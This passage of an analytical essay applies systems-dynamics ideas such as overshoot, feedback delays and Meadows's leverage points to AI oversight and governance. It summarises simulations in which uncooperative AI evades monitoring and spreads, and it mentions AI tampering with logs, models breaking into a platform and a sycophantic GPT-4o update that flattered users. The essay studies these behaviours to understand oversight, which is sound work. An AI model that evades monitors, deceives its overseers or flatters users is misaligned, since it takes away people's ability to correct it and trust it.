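When a harm grows faster, weaker evidence is enough to justify acting early. If L equals C, early action is worthwhile only when the danger is more likely than not. If the harm then doubles twice while people wait, L is four times C, and a probability above 20 percent is enough. After two more doublings, the threshold falls to about 6 percent.

This reasoning can justify almost any precaution if the guess for L is frightening enough, and nobody knows L in advance. It also assumes that the precaution works, which is least certain when people understand the danger poorly. The reasoning is most convincing for measures that have small downsides and are easy to undo. In February 2019, for example, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. It released the model that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. The fear seems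 to have been excessive, but it delayed the full release by only nine months.

### Fast responses and overcorrection

Governments can act faster than the history of the AI Act suggests. In January 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, caused a public outcry by making sexualised images of real people without their consent. The EU responded by banning "nudification" apps, and the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) that the ban had taken effect in December. The response took about 11 months, compared with 79 months for the first high-risk duties. The victims were easy to identify, hardly anyone defended the apps, and lawmakers could add the ban to a bill already under discussion, the Digital Omnibus, which also postponed the high-risk duties.

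However, the 11 months begin with the outcry. An app called DeepNude was already producing fake nude images of women in June 2019, seven and a half years before the ban applied. Most of that delay came before politicians treated the problem as urgent.

Correcting a harm quickly can lead to overcorrection when the information is old. Suppose a harm is 100 units above the acceptable level, and every quarter regulators adjust the rules to remove the whole excess shown in the previous quarter's report. In successive quarters, the excess is 100, 0, −100, −100, 0 and 100, and then the cycle repeats, because the regulators keep reacting to a situation that has already changed. A negative number means that the rules are stricter than they need to be. If the regulators remove only 25% of the reported excess each time, it falls to 75, 50, 31 and 19 without going below zero.

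That gentle response works because the harm in the example does not grow by itself. If the excess instead doubled every six months when left alone, removing 25 percent of the reported figure would be too little, and the excess would eventually grow by about 21 percent per quarter. Removing half would still bring it down. If the excess doubled every quarter when left alone, no fixed share would work, because a share below 100 percent would let it keep growing and a share above 100 percent would produce ever wider swings. With monthly reports and corrections, any share between about 26 and 100 percent would bring this harm under control.

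## Oversight as the limit that AI could outgrow

Slow corrections are most dangerous if there is a point after which people can no longer make them. In *The Limits to Growth*, the world economy outgrows its resources. In the AI version of this argument, AI activity outgrows oversight capacity, meaning the amount and difficulty of AI activity that people and institutions can check and correct.

### The argument in premises

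Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. AI activity grows fast, in both volume and difficulty.
2. At any given time, people and institutions can check and correct only a limited amount of it.
3. Warning signs and responses lag, so AI activity can keep growing after it has passed this limit.
4. Passing the limit lowers it. People lose skills they no longer use, organisations come to depend on AI they can't check, and those who profit from it gain influence over the institutions meant to restrain it.
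5. Control over AI may therefore fail abruptly, and people may not be able to regain it.

Each part of the argument has a counterpart in the cod fishery.

| Role | Cod fishery | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Growing stock | Fishing power | AI activity |
| Limit | Catch the cod can replace each year | Oversight capacity |
| Delay | Three years from scientific advice to a matching quota | Months to notice a problem, often years to regulate it |
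| Erosion | Too few cod left to breed | Lost skills, dependence, captured institutions |
| Collapse | The stock crashes and the fishery closes | People can no longer correct AI systems |

A statement reproduced in the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark warns that automated AI research could speed up development until people can no longer understand or control the results. In 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, ran exercises that simulated a loss of control at an AI company. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that monitoring and response lagged well behind what models could do.

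The comparison is weakest where it treats oversight as the limit. Catching cod faster than the stock can replace them always leaves fewer cod, but an unchecked AI system does no damage if it behaves well. The argument therefore needs another premise, that unchecked AI would misbehave often enough or badly enough to matter. The AI would not have to be hostile. *The Oversight Game* (2025) uses a distinction from the *International AI Safety Report* between active loss of control, in which an AI deliberately undermines human command, and passive loss of control, which nobody intends.

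### Whether oversight can keep up

People can increase oversight capacity by training reviewers, building better tools or changing what an AI system is allowed to do, whereas a fishing fleet can't make cod breed faster by working harder. The relevant quantity is therefore the ratio of AI activity to oversight capacity. If activity doubles every 6 months and capacity every 8, the ratio doubles only every 24 months, because 1/6 − 1/8 = 1/24. Starting at the limit, activity would grow during a one-year delay to four times a fixed limit, but to only about 1.4 times a limit growing at this pace.

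People checking every action by hand will not keep up with AI agents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human approval of each decision as the strongest and slowest kind of control, and one that turns into rubber-stamping when decisions arrive too fast. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and each takes two minutes to review, reviewing them all would take about 42 people working eight-hour days, and ten times as many actions would take about 420.

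Much oversight doesn't require this. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends automated checks and limits on what an agent can do without further permission, so that people can concentrate on the decisions with the largest consequences. Reviewers can also check a random sample of actions. If they find nothing wrong in 3,000 randomly chosen actions, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 are bad overall, whether the system takes a hundred thousand actions or a hundred million.

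Checking a sample of an AI's actions is a poor defence against rare disasters. If one action in a million is catastrophic, a hundred million actions would include about a hundred catastrophic ones, and a sample of 3,000 would almost certainly miss them all.

AI can also do some of the checking. Oversight capacity could then grow about as fast as AI itself, which no physical limit in World3 could do. But this works only if the AI doing the checking is trustworthy, and people have to check that too.

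### Lost skills and recovery

Overseers can lose the ability to oversee by relying on the systems they are supposed to check. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) calls this a central dilemma. People who hand work to AI get less practice and feedback, and they tend to accept its answers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2020 experiment in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI.

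Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, modelled the loss of skills with two variables, human capability and the share of work that people delegate. In the model, capability grows with practice and fades with disuse. It collapses abruptly past a threshold of about 0.85, which is lower when AI takes over a wider range of tasks. Park and colleagues report a close fit (R² = 0.946) to 102 data points from 15 countries in PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds.

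This is weak support for a sudden collapse of oversight. School test scores are poor evidence of the skills of engineers and regulators. As with World3, a good fit to gradual changes also cannot confirm a collapse that has not happened. The erosion may also be preventable. In the model's simulations, making people do 20 percent of the work themselves preserved 92 percent more capability than the baseline.

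The claim that people could not regain control has even less evidence. Gruetzemacher (2026) notes that very little research covers what to do once an AI system is operating outside human control. The lack of plans makes recovery harder but doesn't show that it is impossible. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) separates degrees of loss, from events that could seriously affect national security to a "strict" loss that is permanent and ends in human extinction. Dependence and lost skills could plausibly cause the milder kinds, but a permanent loss requires a further mechanism, such as AI that actively prevents correction.

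### EleutherAI's model of the oversight race

David Johnston built such a mechanism into his model for EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group. The model covers only the work AI does to build the next generation of AI, which it divides into two pools. Uncooperative labour makes future systems harder to oversee and tends to make them uncooperative too, while cooperative labour does the opposite. In practice, Johnston counts behaviour as uncooperative if later, better audits of the same system would flag it.

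People and cooperative AI sometimes produce uncooperative AI by accident, which Johnston calls leakage. Uncooperative AI also reproduces itself. People and cooperative AI build monitoring to find misbehaviour so that developers can fix it. Uncooperative AI works to evade the monitoring, and every expansion of AI labour adds behaviour that nobody monitors yet.

| Symbol | Meaning | Central value |
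|---|---|---|
| u | Uncooperative share of AI labour | 5% today |
| h | Human labour relative to AI labour | 5 today |
| k | Leakage rate | 0.062 |
| r | Reproduction of uncooperative labour relative to cooperative | 1 |
| f | Share of misbehaviour already covered by fixes | 28% today |
| ρ | Rate at which developers fix known problems | 1.27 |
| δ | Share of intercepted labour that is lost, not redirected | 0.7 |
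| a | Strength of evasion relative to monitoring | 2 |
| γ | Turnover of AI systems | 1.75 |

The model measures time by the growth of AI labour, and one unit passes whenever that labour grows 2.7-fold. A prime marks the change per unit. If AI and people leak at the same rate and are equally good at monitoring, as in the central estimate, the equations for labour are:

- G = k(1 − u + h) + ru
- F = 1 − u + h + ru − δfG
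- u′ = γ[(1 − f)G/F − u]
- h′ = −h

G is the uncooperative labour that would appear if there were no fixes, and F is all new labour. The uncooperative share moves toward its fraction of new labour, and human labour counts for less and less as AI labour grows. The remaining equations determine f:

- b′ = m(1 − u + h)/F − ρb − b
- s′ = ρb − s
- e′ = c + amu/F − e
- f = s/(b + s + e)

Here b stands for known but unfixed problems, s for fixed ones and e for everything that escapes monitoring. The constant m sets how productive monitoring work is, and c sets how much unmonitored behaviour comes with growth itself. Both are about 1. The share of misbehaviour that developers can see is (b + s)/(b + s + e), which Johnston puts at 50 percent today.

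At the central values, the uncooperative share rises as human labour shrinks, even if AI does its job at least as well as people do. Today, leakage makes up about 4.5 percent of new labour after fixes and reproduction by uncooperative AI adds 0.6 percent, which keeps the share at about 5 percent. If human labour became negligible and nothing else changed, leakage would still contribute about 4.3 percent, but reproduction would contribute 3.7 percent, raising the total to 8 percent. The larger pool of uncooperative AI would then reproduce more and put more work into evasion.

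On the central path, the uncooperative share eventually settles at about 25 percent. Johnston treats anything above 10 percent as high risk, though he calls that threshold somewhat arbitrary. He ran the model many times with seven uncertain parameters drawn at random from plausible ranges, and the share stayed below 10 percent in 35 percent of these runs.

### What keeps the uncooperative share low

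Several changes to the central path would each bring the share below 10 percent:

- a leakage rate about half as high
- uncooperative AI that reproduces about 30 percent less effectively
- about three times as much monitoring
- fixes about six times as fast

Faster fixes alone can lower the share only to about 8 percent, because developers can't fix what they haven't found. Starting with a smaller uncooperative pool, or with more careful human developers, makes no difference in the long run. In the model, AI does nearly all the monitoring as human labour becomes less important, so the outcome depends on whether cooperative AI builds monitoring faster than growth and evasion undermine it.

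Johnston found no moment at which people hand over control. On the central path, AI labour overtakes human labour in about a year. The uncooperative share passes 10 percent about 1.4 years after that, and 20 percent more than five years after the overtaking. Many random runs go faster. Of the random runs that end above 20 percent, a quarter pass 20 percent within five months of the overtaking. Failure is smooth in all of them because Johnston holds the parameters constant, but a sudden jump in leakage would produce a sudden failure.

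Such a jump would also be easier to notice. Johnston tested this by modelling *AI 2027*, a scenario in which one new AI system turns against its developers, as a jump in leakage to 0.9. Observed misbehaviour rises sharply before it falls, because the new system needs time to develop ways of hiding. Recovery is difficult, however, and even with monitoring and fixes both 30 times as productive, the uncooperative share stays just above 10 percent.

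Ordinary warning signs are less reliable. If observed misbehaviour is no higher than today's when AI labour overtakes human labour, the chance of staying below 10 percent rises from 35 to 60 percent. If it is higher, the chance falls to 29 percent. However, for every good path in the random runs, there is a bad path whose observed misbehaviour stays within two percentage points of the good path's indefinitely. A rise in observed misbehaviour is therefore a useful warning, but a low level can't prove that things are going well.

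### How much depends on the assumptions

The speed of AI growth is central to the overshoot argument, but in this model faster growth only moves the world along the same path more quickly, because monitoring, evasion and the turnover of systems all keep pace with AI labour. This result follows from how Johnston set up the equations and may not be true of the real world.

Johnston estimated the fix rate, ρ, by dividing the time AI labour takes to double, about five months, by the time it takes to halve a known kind of misbehaviour, about four months. If AI labour doubled twice as fast but fixes took just as long, ρ would fall by half, and in the long run the uncooperative share would keep rising instead of settling at 25 percent. A response that runs at human speed would therefore bring back the delay that the model otherwise removes.

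Whether loss of control is irreversible in the model also depends on leakage, which is uncertain. If almost all AI labour were uncooperative and human labour no longer counted, the remaining cooperative AI labour would grow back with leakage below about 0.056 and die out with leakage above it, holding the other parameters at their central values. The central estimate for leakage is 0.062, only slightly above this threshold. Johnston warns that the model is less informative when uncooperative AI is common, so neither result is good evidence about whether people could recover.

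Some of the more pessimistic long-run results also need more growth than is physically possible. EleutherAI's summary for general readers, *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, says that small changes to the central path can lead to full takeover. For example, with a leakage rate of 0.083, the top of Johnston's range for human developers, the equations have no plateau, but the uncooperative share would not reach half until AI labour had grown more than a trillionfold. Johnston classified his random runs by their state after AI labour had grown by a factor of about 10^95. The faster failures are more relevant because they need only a few doublings of AI labour.

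Johnston lists many other limitations of his model. He holds leakage and reproduction rates constant, although both could change as AI improves. He assumes that developers never correct cooperative AI by mistake, so the model can't be used to estimate the harm from false alarms. He also assumes that companies and governments don't respond to rising misbehaviour by spending more on safety or slowing down. He says the evidence for several important parameters is weak enough that better data could readily overturn his estimates.

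The largest uncertainty is what share of misbehaviour is self-propagating. The model assumes all of it is. Johnston says this is not true today, but he makes the assumption because he expects it to become more true. If only a tenth of misbehaviour were self-propagating, the uncooperative pool would end up at about 1.5 percent of AI labour instead of 25 percent. Nobody has measured the real share well enough to choose between these figures, so the 25 percent figure should carry little weight as a forecast.

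### The AI Safety Camp model

*Systems dynamics model for pausing AI* includes the political response that Johnston left out. Will Petillo led the project at AI Safety Camp, a three-month online research programme. The project's original aim was to map ways to reach an international treaty that pauses AI development, according to the programme's announcement, *ai safety camp 11*.

The model has three layers. The reality layer contains AI capability and safety research, the perception layer contains present and future harms, and the response layer contains activism, industry influence and regulation. The main quantities run from 0 to 1, and a capability of 1 means AI that can match people in every area.

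In the system dynamics model, AI capability feeds its own growth through investment and research. Better AI helps safety researchers, whose work increases people's ability to control it, but more capable AI is also harder to control. Advancing capability harms the public and raises the risk of losing control. Both effects add to public grievance, which leads to regulation that slows the growth of capability. Activists speed up this balancing loop, and companies with a stake in AI growth obstruct it. Users can change many of the model's settings to match their own beliefs.

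Petillo's team treats the resulting graphs mainly as a check on its reasoning, and does not tally which settings lead to a pause. It gives a general condition only for a much smaller model, in which a limiter such as regulation tries to catch up with a growing capacity. Two equations reproduce the behaviour it describes:

- dC/dt = g(C − L)
- dL/dt = v(C − L)

C is the capacity, L is the limiter, g is how fast the gap between them drives growth, and v is how fast the gap strengthens the limiter. Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that the gap changes at a rate of g − v. If v is larger than g, the gap closes and capacity levels off. If they are equal, capacity grows linearly. If v is smaller, capacity grows exponentially.

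The final level depends heavily on how far v exceeds g. Suppose capacity starts at 1, the limiter starts at 0 and g is 1. With v at 1.5, capacity stops growing at 3. With v at 1.1, it stops at 11, and with v at 0.9, it never stops growing. Whether regulation halts AI growth in time could therefore depend on a difference of 10 or 20 percent between two rates that nobody has measured.

Delay makes the condition stricter. If the limiter responds to a past value of the gap, no value of v can make capacity level off once the delay exceeds 1/g, which is about 1.44 times capacity's doubling time without a limiter. A weak response lets capacity keep growing, and a strong one causes ever wider swings. For a capability that doubles every five months, the longest workable delay is about seven months.

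The full model has many more steps, and Petillo's team found that each one between an AI incident and regulation weakens the signal and adds delay. The team concluded that faster incident reporting could be more important than it looks, as could anything that amplifies the response, such as leaders who act before the public demands it. Public overreaction could also amplify the response.

These conclusions are reasonable, but the simulation adds little evidence for them. The team first wrote causal stories using published research, then revised the logic whenever the model produced an outcome that seemed implausible. This can expose muddled reasoning, but it also means the results match the team's expectations partly because the team adjusted the model to fit them.

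### Comparing the two simulations

| | EleutherAI | AI Safety Camp |
|---|---|---|
| Growing stock | AI labour used to build AI | AI capability |
| Restraint | Monitoring and fixes | Safety research and regulation |
| Political response to harm | None | Central to the model |
| Source of the numbers | Public audits, company data and guesses | Research and the team's judgment |
| Check against data | One prediction about audits | None |

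In both models, oversight can grow and AI helps to produce it, which is a better picture than a fixed limit. Control then depends on whether oversight grows fast enough. AI makes further oversight easier if people can trust it and harder if they can't. These conclusions come from the structure of the models and don't depend on exact values.

A conclusion that follows from a model's structure can still be wrong. In Johnston's model, human effort stops mattering because he assumes a fixed human workforce, and failure is smooth because his parameters never change. Assumed values also affect quantitative results such as the 25 percent plateau, the 35 percent of random runs that stay under control, the need for three times as much monitoring, and whether regulation catches up with capability.

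Nobody has fitted either model to a history of AI oversight. Johnston took his parameter values from separate sources, such as OpenAI's reports of deception by its models and Google DeepMind's tests for sabotage. He then chose the leakage rate that would keep today's misbehaviour roughly steady. His model implies that newer audits find more misbehaviour in the same AI systems, and he found this pattern in Anthropic's reports. This is weak support for the model, because almost any theory in which audits improve would imply the same pattern.

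The EleutherAI summary answers the objection that loss of control is too complicated to model by pointing to simple models of epidemics, the climate and bank failures. That is a fair defence of simplicity, but researchers have checked epidemic models against many outbreaks, and nobody has data on a single case of AI research passing from human control to stable misbehaviour. Johnston suggests that companies preserve old AI models and audit them again with newer methods, which would at least provide a series of measurements for testing the loss-of-control model.

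### Safety as a property of the whole system

Both simulations reduce oversight to a few quantities. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in her book *Engineering a Safer World* that safety depends on a system of people, rules and machines, not on any one component. An essay that borrows the book's title applies this view to AI. It traces control through the company that runs an AI system, its managers, regulators, courts and the public. To control the level below, each level needs to sense what is happening, understand it, decide what to do and be able to act.

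Oversight capacity depends on a chain of abilities. For example, if an organisation notices 90 percent of serious problems, understands 80 percent of those, decides to act on half of the ones it understands, and succeeds 90 percent of the time when it acts, it corrects about 32 percent of all serious problems. Raising detection to 99 percent would increase this to only 36 percent, whereas acting on 80 percent of the problems it understands would increase it to 52 percent. Companies' spending on better monitoring may therefore achieve little if managers or regulators are unwilling to use the results.

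An excellent oversight component can also fail to protect anyone if it is not in use. When OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026, monitors that could have raised the alarm more than a day earlier were not running, according to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026).

This view changes the erosion premise most. AI can weaken several parts of the chain at once, for example by tampering with logs, influencing voters or helping companies to lobby. Automated research can also weaken the chain without hostile intent, because a laboratory with fewer people has fewer potential whistleblowers and less internal scrutiny. Each failure makes the next one easier, so control would be lost through a series of breaches, rather than on a particular day when AI crosses a single limit. IST's *Q&A* (2026) similarly borrows Ernest Hemingway's description of going bankrupt: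 "Gradually, and then suddenly."

The same connections offer ways to strengthen oversight. AI could help trace which system took an action, protect people from manipulation and give regulators faster analysis. People can also reduce the oversight they need by restricting where they use AI and what it can access. *The Loss of Control Playbook* focuses on such external factors because researchers still understand too little about how a model's abilities and tendencies contribute to a loss of control.

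The systems view is better at finding weak points than at estimating danger. An analyst can always add another level or another way to fail, and a long list of possible failures doesn't show how likely they are. But the systems view does make the sharp limit in the overshoot argument less believable. Oversight may already be inadequate for a few powerful systems while remaining ample for most, so a single ratio of AI activity to oversight capacity could look safe even as people were losing control of the most dangerous systems.

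## Leverage points and policy resistance in AI governance

A map of AI oversight shows many places where someone could intervene, but not which are worth the effort. Donella Meadows tried to rank such places for systems in general. She called them leverage points, meaning places where a small change can have a large effect. Several writers have since used her list to argue that most work on AI governance is too shallow.

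### The twelve points

The essay that Solutions reprinted lists twelve kinds of leverage point, from the weakest (12) to the strongest (1).

| Group | Point | What someone changes |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 12. Numbers | Taxes, subsidies, standards and other settings |
| Physical structure and delays | 11. Buffers | The size of a reserve relative to what flows in and out |
| | 10. Stock-and-flow structure | The physical layout, such as a road network |
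| | 9. Delays | How long feedback takes relative to the speed of change |
| Feedback loops | 8. Balancing loops | The strength of corrections |
| | 7. Reinforcing loops | How strongly growth feeds more growth |
| Information and rules | 6. Information flows | Who can see what |
| | 5. Rules | Incentives, punishments and constraints |
| | 4. Self-organisation | The system's ability to change its own structure |
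| Goals and worldviews | 3. Goals | What the whole system works toward |
| | 2. Paradigms | The shared beliefs that goals and rules come from |
| | 1. Transcending paradigms | The ability to treat every worldview as limited |

Meadows ranked numbers last among leverage points because changing them leaves the rest of the system in place. The US Congress, for example, mostly argues about taxes and spending while the national debt keeps growing. Physical structure can matter enormously, but it is hard to change once built. Hungary laid out its roads so that traffic crossing the country had to pass through central Budapest, and changing speed limits can't fix that.

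Balancing loops fail when the change they correct becomes too large for them to counter, as when a thermostat can't keep a house warm with all the windows open. Meadows therefore thought that slowing growth usually achieves more than strengthening the corrections. She ranked giving people information even higher as a leverage point. Her favourite example is a Dutch housing development where homes with the electricity meter in the front hall used 30 percent less electricity than homes with the meter in the basement.

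Donella Meadows warned readers not to treat her list of leverage points as a recipe. She thought of it in a moment of frustration at a meeting on global trade, and she called its order "slithery", with exceptions to every item. A number can be powerful if it moves into a range that sets off something higher on the list, as a birth rate does when it controls a reinforcing loop. People also tend to find the right leverage point and then push it the wrong way, and systems resist change more at higher leverage points.

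### Where AI measures fall on the list

Compute thresholds combine two kinds of leverage point, numbers and rules. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and its developer then has extra duties. The threshold is a number that determines which developers must follow these rules. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) similarly treats compute governance, the tracking and control of advanced chips, as a policy that spans technical, social and regulatory layers.

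Incident reporting is an information flow. California's 2025 law on frontier AI also limits the delay in that flow, by giving developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. The information's usefulness depends on who receives it. The Dutch meter presumably worked because the people who saw it also paid the bill and controlled the switches. A state office that receives a report but can't order a fix is less able to act on what it learns.

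Liability works as a balancing loop, because a company that has to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to cause less. Meadows gives pollution taxes and performance bonds as similar examples. One could also call liability a rule, since a legislature or court has to create it. The loop is slow because lawsuits take years, and it is weaker for the largest harms. A company with $10 billion in assets can lose no more from a trillion-dollar disaster than from a $10 billion one.

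The Paris Call of November 2026 is a very weak set of rules. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that six countries and ten companies signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. The signatories promised shutdown mechanisms, shared alerts about serious incidents, and outside testing "where appropriate". The Call has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said it lacked teeth.

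Meadows ranks laws above informal social agreements, and the Call is closer to an informal agreement. Much of it is about information. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* lists the French president's aims as independent public assessments of advanced models, faster sharing of alerts and accountability for developers. Shared alerts could be valuable even without penalties, but without a deadline for sending them, nobody can tell when a company has broken its promise to do so.

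Published statements of model values, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, belong with goals among the leverage points only if the system in question is the model. For the AI industry as a whole, the goal is whatever the companies collectively work toward. Meadows thought that corporations usually pursue growth and control over their surroundings, whatever they declare. A company could train a model to follow an admirable document and still release the model too early.

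### Who has applied the list to AI

Nabavi and Browne (2022), in *Five Ps*, made the most direct attempt to apply Meadows's twelve leverage points to AI governance. They sorted the points into four zones (parameter, process, pathway and purpose) and argued that most work on "responsible AI" stays in the first two. In their example, a social media company that finds its platform spreads misinformation can adjust its algorithms (parameter), diversify its development teams (process), set up an ethics board (pathway) or stop trying to maximise engagement (purpose). They argue that if engagement remains the goal, the algorithms will keep rewarding inflammatory posts however often engineers adjust them.

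Nabavi and Browne recommend that planners ask questions in every zone before choosing a measure, including who makes the rules, who has access to information and who will lose. They also admit that a for-profit company is unlikely to back a change that would reduce its revenue. This is a serious problem for their advice, which ends with changing the company's purpose.

*From Intelligence to Wisdom*, an essay by a blogger writing as s1m0n, sorts AI safety work into the levels of parameters, feedback, design and intent. It warns that companies can bypass or game limits on compute, but considers these limits necessary because they gain time. It recommends combining levels, for example in a regulation that requires both transparency and technical standards. *Decoding the Black Box* (2025) is more cautious and picks data transparency, wider consultation and regular audits as leverage points because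 they need no radical change.

These writers disagree about where measures belong on the list of leverage points. s1m0n treats audits as a kind of buffer, near the bottom of the list, while *Decoding the Black Box* puts them among the most effective places to intervene. s1m0n groups delays with parameters, while Nabavi and Browne put the question of reducing them under process. If careful readers can place the same measure several steps apart, its rank is weak evidence of how well it will work.

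### Five traps

Meadows also described common structures that defeat well-meant policies, and these are easier to recognise in AI governance than the exact ranks of leverage points. In 1967 Romania's government banned abortion for women under 45 to raise the birth rate. The rate tripled, then fell nearly to its old level as women turned to dangerous illegal abortions, and the maternal death rate tripled. *Thinking in Systems* uses this case to explain policy resistance, in which actors respond to a policy in ways that cancel its effect. Each actor wants the same stock at a different level, so when one moves it closer to their goal, the others try harder to move it back.

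The fight over AI laws in American states has the same structure. As states drafted safety bills, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others backed Leading the Future, a political fund that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its first declared target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's AI safety bill. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. Part of each side's money only offsets the other's. Meadows recommends looking for a goal that everyone shares, which here could be keeping criminals from stealing AI models.

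A standard can also slip because people adjust it to poor results, which Meadows calls drift to low performance. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets out its safeguards against severe harm, allowing it to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to remain more protective than the competitor. But the clause still ties its standard to the least careful company in the field, and if every company adopted one, a single careless release could lower standards everywhere. Meadows recommends keeping standards absolute or tying them to the best performance instead, though an absolute standard can put a company at a disadvantage in a race.

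Rule beating means obeying the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. When Vermont introduced a complex approval process for dividing land into lots of ten acres or less, it ended up with an extraordinary number of lots slightly larger than ten acres. Nvidia did something similar after October 2022, when the United States restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded limits on both computing performance and the speed of connections to other chips. The company soon offered China the A800, a version of its A100 with the same computing performance but with the connection speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. A year later, the government dropped the connection-speed test and wrote new limits, and Nvidia designed another chip to fit those.

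Relying on outside help can erode the ability to manage without it, a trap called shifting the burden to the intervenor. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot precancerous growths. In examinations without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found such growths fell from 28.4 percent before its introduction to 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused part of the drop. If the effect is real, the people who oversee AI could lose their skills in the same way. Meadows didn't think shifting a burden is always bad, and gave the smallpox vaccine as a clearly worthwhile example. The danger is greatest when the help can fail and nobody has kept the old skill.

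The last trap is seeking the wrong goal. In an April 2025 update of its GPT-4o model, OpenAI used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal. The new version flattered users and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company's measurements had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that something was wrong. Governments can make the same mistake by counting effort instead of results. The number of AI policy initiatives, for example, doesn't measure whether AI has become safer. Nabavi and Browne mention that by January 2021 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, was tracking more than 300 of them.

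### A compute threshold, step by step

Suppose a government wants to monitor dangerous models closely and, like the EU, sets the threshold at 10^25 training calculations. This is a sensible starting point because companies know roughly how much computing a model will need before they train it, and more computing has usually meant more capability. For most language models, the number of training calculations is about six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of words or word fragments it trains on.

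DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, shows how a capable model can fall below the line. It uses 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion word fragments:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

DeepSeek trained its model with a third of the computing set as the threshold in European law, yet reported results comparable to those of the leading closed models. The company had found methods that need less computing, as other companies do all the time, and nothing suggests that it was avoiding the law. If the computing needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a model that first took 10^25 calculations to train takes only about 1.3 × 10^24 two years later, so increasingly capable models fall below a fixed threshold.

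Whether a company deliberately stays under the threshold of 10^25 calculations depends on the size of the model it plans to train. If the computing behind leading models grows fivefold a year, stopping 10 percent short of the threshold sets a company back less than a month, so a company that had planned a model of about this size may well trim it. A company competing with models trained on 10^27 calculations would fall almost three years behind by staying under the threshold, so it will accept the duties or lobby to change them.

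| How developers adapt | What a designer could change | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Train equally capable models with less computing | Lower the threshold regularly | The rule covers more and more harmless models |
| Train a small model on a large model's answers | Count the computing behind those answers | They may come from another company's model |
| Build on a model that someone else trained | Count the inherited computing | The original developer may not publish the figure |
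| Let a finished model compute for longer on each question | Test what the model can do | It may recognise the tests |

The EU's lawmakers foresaw some of this. The AI Act counts fine-tuning and the production of artificial training data toward the total. The European Commission can change the threshold and designate models below it as posing systemic risk. Developers can argue that a model above it poses no such risk.

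Lowering the threshold is the obvious fix, but it soon becomes impractical. If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months, the threshold would have to fall 64-fold in four years, from 10^25 to about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Training a model at the lower threshold costs roughly $200,000 on Nvidia H100 chips rented at $2 an hour, compared with about $14 million at the original one. The rule would then cover many universities and small companies.

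A better fix is to attach fewer duties to the threshold itself. The law could require a developer whose model crosses it only to report the model and allow tests, and the results could determine any further duties. The threshold would then be a way to gather information. The government could also apply the duties to companies that spend more than a certain amount on AI research, since a company would find it harder to disguise its whole budget than to trim one model. The law would have to count related companies together, because a company could otherwise split itself in two to stay under the limit.

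*Thinking in Systems* recommends treating rule beating as feedback on the rule. A regulator could do this by comparing the number of models just below the regulatory threshold with the number just above it each year. If far more are just below, developers are probably designing around the threshold, and the regulator knows which models to examine first. Tightening the rule without finding out why people evade it can make the distortion worse.

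### Do deeper points work better?

The evidence for Meadows's ranking is thin. She gives no source for the story about the Dutch meters, although s1m0n retells it as a finding by researchers. Better-documented effects are much smaller. In *Social norms and energy conservation* (2011), Hunt Allcott evaluated letters that told about 600,000 American households how their energy use compared with their neighbours', and found that use fell by about 2 percent on average. A letter differs from a meter in the hall, but the gap between 2 percent and the 30 percent in the Dutch story suggests that not every new flow of information will have so large an effect.

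Meadows's other main support is Forrester's world model, in which slower growth helped more than faster technology. That result depends on the model's assumptions, and Meadows drew on the same modelling tradition when she wrote her list, so the result isn't an independent check on the list.

Meadows's list also mixes how much a change would achieve with how hard it is to make. Halving a delay reduces overshoot as much as halving the growth rate, but she ranked delays lower because they are harder to change. However, she ranked paradigms near the top even though she thought whole societies resist changing them more than anything else. Some delays in AI governance look fairly easy to shorten, for instance by setting a deadline for incident reports, so they may deserve a higher rank.

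The value of a measure depends on both its effect and its chance of success. A rule that would cut a harm by 5 percent and has an 80 percent chance of passing reduces the harm by 4 percent on average. A campaign to change the industry's goals that would cut the harm by 60 percent but has a 5 percent chance of success reduces it by 3 percent on average. If the campaign's chance were 10 percent, it would be the better choice. These odds are usually guesses, which is a good reason to support several kinds of measure at once.

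The cod fishery can be cited for or against Meadows's ranking. The decision that mattered most in 1989 was a number, the quota, but the minister set it high to protect jobs, so one could say the goal was the real cause. Meadows's exception for powerful numbers allows the same reinterpretation in almost any case, which makes the ranking very hard to refute. In a fair test, researchers would rank a large set of policies before seeing their results. Nobody seems to have done this for AI. Until someone does, the ranking is more useful for noticing neglected kinds of intervention than for choosing between them.

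### The objection that systems fight back

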